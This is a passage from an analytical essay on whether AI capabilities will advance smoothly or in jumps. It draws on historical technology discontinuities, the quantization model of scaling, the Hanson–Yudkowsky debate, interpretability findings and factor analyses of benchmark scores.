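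The intercontinental ballistic missile is an even clearer case. It coasts unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel very fast to go far. The fastest earlier way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic was the Lockheed Constellation, a 1945 airliner, at 288 knots. AI Impacts calculates that the first missile would have had to travel below 2,314 knots to avoid a 100-year discontinuity. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7, which made the first successful test flight in 1957, probably averaged around 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend.

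A large jump was therefore certain once missiles overtook aeroplanes at this task, and Grace thinks an observer could have predicted it. Rocket speeds were visibly growing faster than aircraft speeds, and simple physics gave the speed needed to cross an ocean. She also notes that there would have been no jump if aeroplanes had improved as quickly as rockets.

Four of the ten clearest large jumps (the two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight and the missile) come from measures of speed across the Atlantic. A technology's speed counts on these measures only if it can cross the whole ocean. Something similar could happen with an AI system that was very fast but too unreliable to use unsupervised. Its speed would count for little until it became reliable enough, when all of it would count at once.

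### Are broader measures smoother in practice?

If averaging matters, measures that depend on many qualities should jump less often than measures of a single quality. AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends into categories that allow a rough check. Technical features are basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of a light. Product features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable qualities that fall well short of a product's whole purpose. Measures of product performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, come closer to that purpose.

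| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities over ten years | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gap between 4.6 and 0.3 is in the direction expected from averaging. How quickly a machine cleans cotton depends on several of its qualities, so a leap in one of them should affect its speed less.

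There are only six performance trends, though, with two discontinuities between them. One more trend with eleven discontinuities, as many as the team found in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships, would raise the rate from 0.3 to 1.9 per trend. The product features also overlap. Two measures of ship size and four measures of structure height account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities in the investigation. The seventeen in naval ship size disappear if we assume that ships were growing along a hyperbola. Removing them would still leave product features with about 3.5 per trend, so the ranking would not change, but the exact ratio means very little. The counts also include the many jumps that the team did not consider robust, and the team picked the trends because they looked likely to jump.

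Effort could explain the pattern in the table just as well as averaging. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smooth on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. Performance matters more to people than any one feature does, so the measures that combine the most qualities also attract the most effort. If effort smooths the trend, the large number of people now working on general AI capability is a reason to expect steady progress, even if the underlying skills rise together. Those correlated skills would remove much of the smoothing if it came from averaging instead.

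AI Impacts expects the same pattern when one category sits inside another. The distance a dollar buys on a Xootr, a brand of scooter, should be jumpier than the distance it buys on scooters in general, which should be jumpier than the figure for all transport. Grace has a similar intuition about the top speeds of Volkswagens, cars and all vehicles, but she isn't sure it makes sense, because a narrow trend can shoot up and cross the broader one.

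Top speed is a record, not an average. If the fastest Volkswagen goes from 100 to 150 miles per hour when another car can already do 145, the overall record rises by only 5, because the other car was already nearly as fast. A newcomer that is far ahead of all its rivals, as the missile was, raises the record by nearly its whole lead. A broad category is therefore smooth in this sense only when it contains several competitors of about the same standard.

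Grace also mentions some evidence against the idea that progress is smoother in things with more parts. If the idea were right, the energy density of fuel should be jumpier than the power of an engine, which should be jumpier than the speed of a car. Measures from basic physics should be among the jumpiest of all, but the eight that her team examined were not especially jumpy. The technical features had 1.0 discontinuities per trend, far fewer than the product features but more than product performance. With so few trends in each group, we can conclude at most that breadth is not the only thing that matters.

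### How nuclear weapons jumped on one measure

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a huge jump that seems to disappear in a broader measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per unit weight to about twice its power. The bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this was about 7,000 years ahead of trend, or more than 3,000 years ahead under other reasonable assumptions about the earlier curve. It attributes the size of the jump more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to the chain reaction that sets off the bomb.

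Buyers of explosives also care about price, and the amount of explosive energy that a dollar buys depends on two things:

*energy per dollar = energy per kilogram ÷ cost per kilogram*

In 2014 dollars, energy equal to a ton of TNT cost about $5,600 from ammonium nitrate and $10,500 from TNT itself. From an early nuclear bomb, it cost about $16,800 counting only the expense of making one more bomb, or about $111,000 including each bomb's share of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the weapon. These numbers imply that a kilogram of bomb cost thousands of times as much as a kilogram of TNT, which roughly offset the increase in explosive power.

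The cost evidence is weak, and supports only the modest claim that the first nuclear weapons were not obviously more cost-effective than ordinary explosives. The price of one bomb comes from an anecdote about a conversation just before take-off, while the figures for ordinary explosives cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the weapon. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices to measure a discontinuity against. Later nuclear weapons may have been far cheaper, since a very rough estimate for a 2013 American plan is $400 per ton.

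Even if nuclear weapons hardly changed cost-effectiveness, they made it possible for a single aircraft to destroy a city. Steady progress in an index of AI skills is therefore limited reassurance. If designing dangerous pathogens were one of a hundred equally weighted skills, a jump equal to a century of progress in that skill would add only a year of progress to the average, so the average would be the wrong measure of the danger.

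### How abrupt skills could add up to a smooth curve

In the historical cases, averaging is mostly an interpretation that researchers apply afterwards, but machine learning has a worked-out theory of it. As developers train larger neural networks on more data, average error falls smoothly and predictably, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain both facts together in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

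They assume that a network learns a large number of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. Usefulness falls off according to a power law, so that predictions call on the quantum in k-th place with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the avoidable error that remains comes from all the others. Adding up their frequencies gives:

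*remaining error ∝ n^−α*

This is a smooth curve, even though every quantum arrives all at once. Each new quantum removes about α/n of the remaining error. If α is 0.4, the quantum after the first ten removes about 4%, and the one after the first thousand removes about 0.04%. If every quantum takes up the same room in the network, n grows in proportion to the network's size, and the error falls with size along the same curve. The error falls more slowly with the amount of data, because the rarer a quantum is, the more text is needed to provide enough examples of it.

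To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 simple tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether three particular positions in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or an even number of ones. The positions differed from task to task, and some tasks came up far more often than others. On any one task, the error stayed level for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, and the total error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the data to have the structure their theory assumes.

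The evidence from real language models is more ambiguous. Michaud and colleagues studied seven models from the Pythia family, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The error in predicting some words fell abruptly at a certain model size, but for most words it fell at several sizes, which fits the theory if those predictions draw on several quanta. The researchers admit that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is fundamentally smooth, and they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. Some of the abrupt drops could also be noise, because they did not have repeated training runs at each size.

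They then tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 predictions according to how each would change the network's parameters. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

Later work has kept the basic idea but changed much of the rest. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts well how error falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, seems to fit published results better on this point, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to motivate a formula in which network size and the supply of distinct data jointly limit how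 many skills a model can learn. Researchers still find the idea useful, but that does not show that skills really are discrete.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing more directly. They trained a network on 64 tasks much like those of Michaud and colleagues. The drop in the combined error was 22.6 times as drawn out as the drop in error on a typical task. They also trained a small language-style network to turn numerals into English number names, and found 13 candidate quanta in it. With so few, the average error still fell in visible steps. They cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who split the error of language models up by groups of examples and also found breakthroughs hidden by the average. But Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried their own method on ordinary text or on large language models.

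All these curves plot error against size, data or training, not time. If a laboratory suddenly trained a network a hundred times larger than any before it, one release could add many quanta at once. The trend over time would then jump even though the scaling curve stayed smooth.

The original model also treated quanta as independent, though Michaud and colleagues suspected they were not. Minniti and colleagues made them depend on each other. In one experiment, they gave a network 32 tasks, each of which needed its own skill and one shared by all the tasks. The error on one of these tasks fell partway when the network learned the task's own skill, stayed there, and then collapsed when it learned the shared one. A network that learns a shared skill late could master many tasks at the same moment, and averaging over those tasks would do little to soften the jump.

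## Is general intelligence one mechanism or many separate skills?

AI research as a whole could follow the same pattern as Minniti and colleagues' small network. If today's systems lack a single mechanism that every mental skill depends on, finding it could improve all the skills at once. But if general intelligence is a large collection of separate tools and facts, people will have to add them piece by piece, and general capability should rise fairly smoothly.

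Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008 and again in a live debate in 2011. Hanson says the key issue is how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Yudkowsky expected these general insights to be powerful enough for one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, but Hanson doubted it.

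### Yudkowsky's case for a few deep insights

Yudkowsky wrote a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They first evolve the ability to add five, then a separate ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually the special cases cover almost everything they meet, so a general ability to add would give them no advantage. A person who understands addition doesn't need the special cases.

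He calls this kind of knowledge "insight" because it makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. From science, he gives the example of Newton's calculus. He sees the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, as a similar case because it could make many more kinds of protein than cells were using when it evolved. If intelligence depends on insights like these, AI researchers could spend decades collecting special cases and then find a general method that makes most of them unnecessary.

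In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that intelligence looked like a group of major systems that each do a particular job and cooperate, much as the body has one big heart and not a hundred little ones. He does not think it is literally one mechanism, but with so few important parts, an improvement to one could make a large difference to the whole.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws his main evidence from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. By his figures we share 95% of our DNA with them, and our lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he doubts that size explains much. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. He concludes that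 the difference lies mostly in the brain's algorithms, meaning how it processes information.

He also sees no sign that each improvement was much harder than the one before. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this comparison is greatly oversimplified.

Even here, he describes a series of changes. In 2008 he guessed that apes that were better at modelling others became better at modelling themselves, and that this helped language to develop, which led to politics and then to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He concedes that the fossil record can't confirm the order. In this account, natural selection works at a steady pace, but each improvement makes the next one easier to reach, so from a distance the changes would look something like a jump.

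Yudkowsky also notes that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that human reasoning has many known faults, which suggests that a better design is possible. Hanson replies that the correlation could come from a general difference in brain chemistry, or from clever people having children together. He adds that the faults may not be signs of a missing insight, since any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources.

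### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson thinks minds, like cities, consist of many parts that depend on one another, so they are best improved gradually. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how the people there organise themselves, yet nobody understands very deeply why the city works so well. A city works well mostly by getting many details right, so nobody worries that somebody will discover a theory of cities, build a far better one and charge people trillions to live in it, although this is possible in principle.

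In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes progress in which each technology gives inventors a starting point for others. Mechanical gears lead to the steam engine, which leads to the railway, over decades or centuries. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, Hanson cites the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Its performance rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total variation. He expects intelligence to work the same way, through many tools that are each useful for several things but not for everything.

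Hanson has also proposed a test on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He cites a comparison in *Science* of citation counts across fields. It divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 counts the same as one with 500 in a field that averages 100. After this adjustment, most fields have almost the same distribution of citations. Hanson reasons that if AI research advanced in unusually big steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He expected recent machine learning to look like other fields, but had not measured it when he wrote the post.

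Citations are weak evidence about the size of discoveries. The passage Hanson quotes from *Science* says that papers gain citations partly because they already have many, so the same citing habits could produce the same curve in fields whose discoveries differ greatly in size. Hanson also considers the possibility that a paper's citations depend on its rank within its field, which would give every field the same curve however big its best discovery was. He thinks this is unlikely, and suggests that patent data might be more relevant.

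Even if most innovations are small, their combined effect may be large. A reader of Hanson's post points out that the first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which produced any nuclear yield by itself. Together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

### The quarrel over Cyc and AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought in 2008 might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI. Lenat concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a program had enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible. If Lenat was right, a clever new design would probably not be enough without a great deal of knowledge.

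Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would have almost nothing left except some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if we replaced every word they spoke or heard with a random label. Yudkowsky also argued that a mind's design comes before its knowledge, because nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that we can't train chimpanzees to do.

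Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed the argument after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky emphasised that it played better than its predecessors without centuries of human knowledge of the game, and he thought this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson compared it to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change our estimate of how often earthquakes of different sizes occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also said that great skill at one task suggests little about what a wide range of tasks requires, and that only broad sets of skills would be suggestive.

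Hanson has the stronger argument about AlphaGo Zero, since Go is a single game with fixed rules. But he also says what evidence would count against his view, so the broad AI systems that came later are a fairer test of it.

### Do humans show that intelligence can jump?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees. They disagree about whether this came from a jump in the intelligence of individual brains.

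AI Impacts objects that evolution was selecting for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, not for the things humans are good at, such as science. It is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at prospering in this way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless as scientists because evolution never selected them for doing science. AI developers do select for useful reasoning, he argues, so they should get somewhat worse versions of human reasoning well before they match it. AI Impacts likewise concludes that selection for human-like success could have produced a recognisably human-like but less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

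This is close to the marshmallow unicorn argument that a measure can jump if nobody has been working on it. That argument loses some force if developers can also overlook things. According to a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, simple changes must have made apes much better at accumulating culture, because otherwise humans could not have evolved. The question for AI is whether developers will miss changes that are just as simple and powerful. Unlike natural selection, developers can look ahead, but they can only pursue the improvements they think of.

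Yudkowsky disputes the claim that evolution was not selecting for intelligence. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had brought little advantage, evolution would have kept the energy saving and the brain would have shrunk. But the brain grew as its algorithms improved, so better thinking must have been worth the extra energy. This is good evidence that our ancestors were selected for intelligence at some stage. However, brain growth over millions of years fits just as well with Christiano's view that such selection started late and then produced continuous progress.

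### How much of the gap is culture?

Hanson attributes what set humans apart to culture. Humans had more precise language than chimpanzees, so they could pass on more of what they learned, and their free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. He also argues that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, rather than immediately making it larger, as we would expect from a better way of sharing discoveries.

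A simple model shows how sensitive this process can be. Suppose each generation makes discoveries worth one unit of knowledge and passes on a share c of everything it knows:

*knowledge of the next generation = c × knowledge of this generation + 1*

If c, the fraction of its knowledge that a species passes on, is below 1, knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − c). A species that passes on half of what it knows ends up with 2 units, one that passes on 90% with 10, and one that passes on 99% with 100. The individuals in all three species are equally good at making discoveries, so a small improvement in memory or speech could produce a very large difference in achievement.

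The model leaves out population, writing and differences in individual ability, all of which surely mattered. But it shows why we can infer little from Moon landings about how much better one human brain is than one chimpanzee brain. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said that researchers who study human uniqueness trace language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain. He would see evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains as a reason to change his view.

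Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and argues both sides of it. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, so individual ability must matter. But nobody discovers electricity and learns to use it alone, so shared knowledge matters too. If humans gained mainly by crossing a threshold that allowed knowledge to accumulate, later minds couldn't gain as much by crossing it again.

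His final answer is that more thresholds probably lie ahead. People can only share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while AIs could copy a complete skill from one system to another. Humans might be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%. He acknowledges that the first 1% could still have brought most of the benefit. In the model above it does not, because going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies knowledge by ten, just as going from 90% to 99% does. But that result depends on each generation making discoveries at the same rate, however much it already knows.

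Even if Hanson is right about culture, the human case involves a general mechanism, because better sharing of knowledge would have improved hunting, toolmaking and medicine together. The precedent is not evidence that AI will get a comparable boost, since AI systems that learn from human writing have already acquired much of what culture accumulated. Better sharing between AI systems could still improve them further.

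Another version of the argument starts from human history. Evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned much faster than evolution could change them. By analogy, training might produce something inside an AI that gains abilities faster than training can add them. Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One difference is that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas training stores what an AI learns in the network, which developers can copy.

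### Dividing the work among many services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposes what he calls comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general AI. Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) describes a world in which separate systems translate, plan, interpret requests, and develop and test other systems. Learning to do a task is a separate service from doing it. Together, the services could do everything a general AI could do, without any of them having broad goals of its own.

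Drexler's view resembles Hanson's, but it concerns how much work a single system does rather than how much progress a single discovery brings. Even if Drexler is right about how people will organise AI, capability could still jump, because one discovery about learning could improve hundreds of services at about the same time. Equally, one system could do all the work and still improve through thousands of small changes.

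His critics mostly question whether separate services can compete with a single general agent. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, argued that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) usually works best when one network learns a whole task from start to finish, without engineers dividing it into stages. This had already proved true in vision and language, and seemed to be proving true in robotics. Shah expected services to arrive first because they need less computing power, but he thought a single general agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic added that if many services need the same abilities, combining them is probably more efficient.

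Hanson replies with an argument from the economics of firms. A company tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, and otherwise buys it from someone else. This is one reason the economy has not merged into a few giant firms, as Marx and Engels expected. Hanson thinks similar considerations will limit the size of AI systems. The comparison works less well if the same network can take on another task with little extra work, since a company usually has to hire people who already have the skills it needs.

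### If only scale is missing

AI Impacts calls the simplest one-mechanism theory "one algorithm" and lists several reasons to think intelligence might be simple. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly, and the mental moves that Go requires might be enough for a large class of intellectual work, given some way of handling different contexts. Deep learning may already be the algorithm, in which case it only needs adjustment and more hardware.

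The group was not persuaded, because simple inventions are common and large jumps are not. To change its mind, it would need a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and it would have to learn that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that its own search missed.

If deep learning is already the algorithm needed for general intelligence and only hardware is missing, progress should be steadier. Some people expect a jump even then, reasoning that if a brain four times larger made the difference between chimpanzees and humans, a fairly small increase in computing power might do the same for AI. AI Impacts answers that if hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for example because somebody had just found the algorithm that made extra hardware so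 valuable.

Developers have since tried something like this experiment by repeatedly quadrupling the computing power they use to train their largest models. No single fourfold increase has brought a change comparable to the step from chimpanzee to human. This is evidence against the argument from brain size, but not against Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution, since he thinks the important differences were algorithmic.

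The more dangerous combination would be a new algorithm and plenty of existing hardware, because developers could then apply the algorithm at full scale almost immediately.

### One method, with many additions

The biggest change since 2008 is that developers now build systems for many purposes from the same general model. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then adapt it to tasks such as answering questions, translating and writing programs. Translation systems once had parts built to analyse a sentence's grammar, but a pretrained model can learn to translate without them.

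Shah's prediction has held up well here, and language models are better evidence for Yudkowsky than AlphaGo Zero was. Hanson had asked for broad sets of skills, and had also agreed it would be relevant if AI systems became more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Language models come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Larger models often have much the same basic design as smaller ones but can do many more kinds of task.

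However, a simple learning method can produce a very complicated network. To predict text well, for example, a network may have to learn millions of facts and habits of language. Although pretraining shows that developers don't need a separate method for each skill, the network may still have to acquire the skills one by one.

Much of the later work also looks like an accumulation of separate skills. Developers train models on large collections of exercises, such as programming problems that software can mark, and connect the models to tools such as search engines and calculators. If practice at programming also makes a model better at planning or law, the exercises are improving a shared ability. If it mostly helps with programming, developers will need a very large number of exercises, and general capability should grow more gradually.

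### What researchers find inside the models

Scores alone can't show whether a model uses the same machinery for different tasks, so researchers also study its internal workings. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something like a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory that most of the brain's processing happens automatically, but a small part of its contents becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses.

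MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains how Gurnee and colleagues looked for a global workspace in language models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a pattern of activity inside the network affects what the model eventually writes, averaged across many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) The concepts the lens picks out make up what they call the J-space, which they argue has the properties expected of a workspace.

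Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a limited set of a model's representations to the thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. If the comparison is right, many of the model's skills may depend on these representations, and improving them could help all of those skills. But the method looks specifically for concepts that the model can put into words, so it is not very surprising that the model can report them. The more important evidence is whether the model uses the same concepts in tasks that require reasoning.

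Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, examine the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say the J-space lies in a band of the network's middle layers. They wrote the commentary after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Their close involvement makes the commentary well informed, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments.

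*J-Space* (2026), a more sceptical article, notes that researchers have often claimed before to read the minds of language models. Anthropic's own *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already traced hidden reasoning steps, poetry planning and multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A multilingual circuit is a more modest kind of shared mechanism, because improving it could help in all the languages it handles without helping with arithmetic.

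Some evidence also points to many separate skills. The quanta that Minniti and colleagues found look like a small collection of task-specific rules, but their network performed only one narrow task. Michaud and colleagues' evidence for separate skills in language models is weak.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because global workspace theory combines many specialised processes with a small shared space. In a model built this way, improving one process would mainly help with one type of task, while improving the shared space could help with many. To learn how much general capability depends on the shared space, researchers would need to damage or improve it in several models and see how many skills changed.

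### Which predictions held

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described language models in advance, so some of these judgements depend on how we interpret what they wrote.

| Prediction or expectation | Who held it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written knowledge, as in Cyc, is a hopeless route to general AI | Yudkowsky | Largely right; models learned from ordinary text |
| Serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge matters as much as Lenat thought | Hanson | Wrong about the source of the knowledge |
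| Broad ability will come mainly from vast knowledge and computing power | Hanson | Largely right |
| Better algorithms will matter more than extra hardware | Yudkowsky | Doubtful; both have mattered a great deal |
| One project could go from very little ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks | Yudkowsky | Has not happened |
| The AI boom of the 2010s looks no different from earlier ones | Hanson | Hard to defend, given how many skills single models now have |
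| Human-level AI is probably at least a century away | Hanson | Still open, but looks much too slow |

Hanson was closer to right about what general AI would be made of, but Yudkowsky was closer on how little of it people would have to write by hand. Many small improvements can add up quickly if enough people work on them and can all use the same general method, so Hanson's view of innovation did not by itself imply his slow timetable.

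Yudkowsky's claim about rapid self-improvement is harder to judge. He expected an AI to stall without outside help until it was good enough at improving itself, and then to improve rapidly, with only a narrow range of ability between the two stages. Systems that still rely on people to direct their development are not a proper test of this claim.

Researchers could also still discover a missing mechanism. One candidate is long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. An AI that kept learning from its own work might improve at almost every long task. The size of the jump would depend on how well the existing substitutes worked. Developers can already let a model keep notes and search its earlier work, and if these methods become good enough before anyone finds a better form of memory, much of the gain will have come before the discovery.

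## Testing whether AI skills rise together

Averaging smooths out jumps only if different skills jump at different times. Researchers can't yet tell from the inside of language models how much of a model's ability comes from shared mechanisms, so they have mostly looked for shared abilities in test scores. They borrow their method from psychology, where Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability accounts for the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and look for a common factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation.

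### How to find a common factor

Suppose a company releases five models, a year apart, and tests each on three subjects. These scores are invented:

| Model | Maths | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Third | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Fourth | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Fifth | 60 | 70 | 80 |

We rescale each column so that all three tests have the same average and the same spread. Then we find the weighted sum of the three tests, called the factor, that reproduces as much of the table as possible. The weights here are almost equal, so the factor is close to a plain average of the rescaled scores. We can guess all three of a model's scores fairly well from its value on the factor. The factor misses some details, such as the second model being better at code than its overall standing suggests.

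The three pairs of tests have correlations of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94, and the factor explains 97% of the variation. If every pair among n tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

*share explained by the first factor = r + (1 − r)/n*

When the correlations differ, putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share the first factor could have. That share is at least 1/n even when the tests are unrelated, so researchers often compare their result with random data of the same shape.

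This calculation finds a principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method that also allows for variation specific to each test. The studies below use both methods, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that the models' ability consisted of three factors rather than one. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. The first share looks low partly because the method divides the common variation among three correlated factors. By the formula above, a single principal component would have explained at least 58%. Burnell and colleagues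 acknowledged that the statistical fit was poor with so few models.

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac removed redundant entries from a public leaderboard, leaving 591 models, and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation, as Kearns recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They thought "achievement" described the factor better than "intelligence" because they saw little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

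In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict how models would do on new tasks by treating performance as the result of a few underlying capabilities. They assumed that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those capabilities. According to Kearns, the first of these explained about 80% of the variation among 77 models on seven benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks in several steps as an agent, using only results from simpler, non-agent tests. This suggests that the two kinds of skill have a good deal in common.

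Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a more varied set of tests. It combines 39 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) finds that the first component accounts for about half of the variation in the underlying data, and that models ranking higher on it tend to score higher on all the benchmarks that count most towards it. A second component was borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was among the bottom five.

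Studies from 2026 also find that a single factor explains most of the variation among AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, reports that one factor explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, compared with a typical 40–60% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In creative work, *AGC-Bench* reports 81.5% for 83 models in six domains.

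| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, alongside two other large factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
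| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |

The first factor's share tends to be highest where there are few tests. This is partly arithmetic, since the formula adds (1 − r)/n to the share, and partly because a short list of tests is usually less varied. Epoch AI's figure of about a half is probably the best guide to a broad range of benchmarks, though Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

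### Why a model does well on everything

A strong factor could have very different causes. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

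These worlds resemble the one-mechanism and many-skills views of intelligence, and have the same implications for jumps. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, though not conclusive, since specialised training might also improve other skills.

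Much of the common factor seems to reflect model size. Kearns compared 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's number of parameters. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard to separate a general factor from the skills specific to each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose strongly and reliably with size. Most of the separate skills hardly changed with size, except the one specific to a general knowledge test.

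To test whether models have some general ability apart from their size, researchers have to control for size. But a sudden increase in size could itself cause a jump, and then the correlation between scores that is due to size would be the one that matters. If developers instead increase size steadily, all the scores will rise together without jumping.

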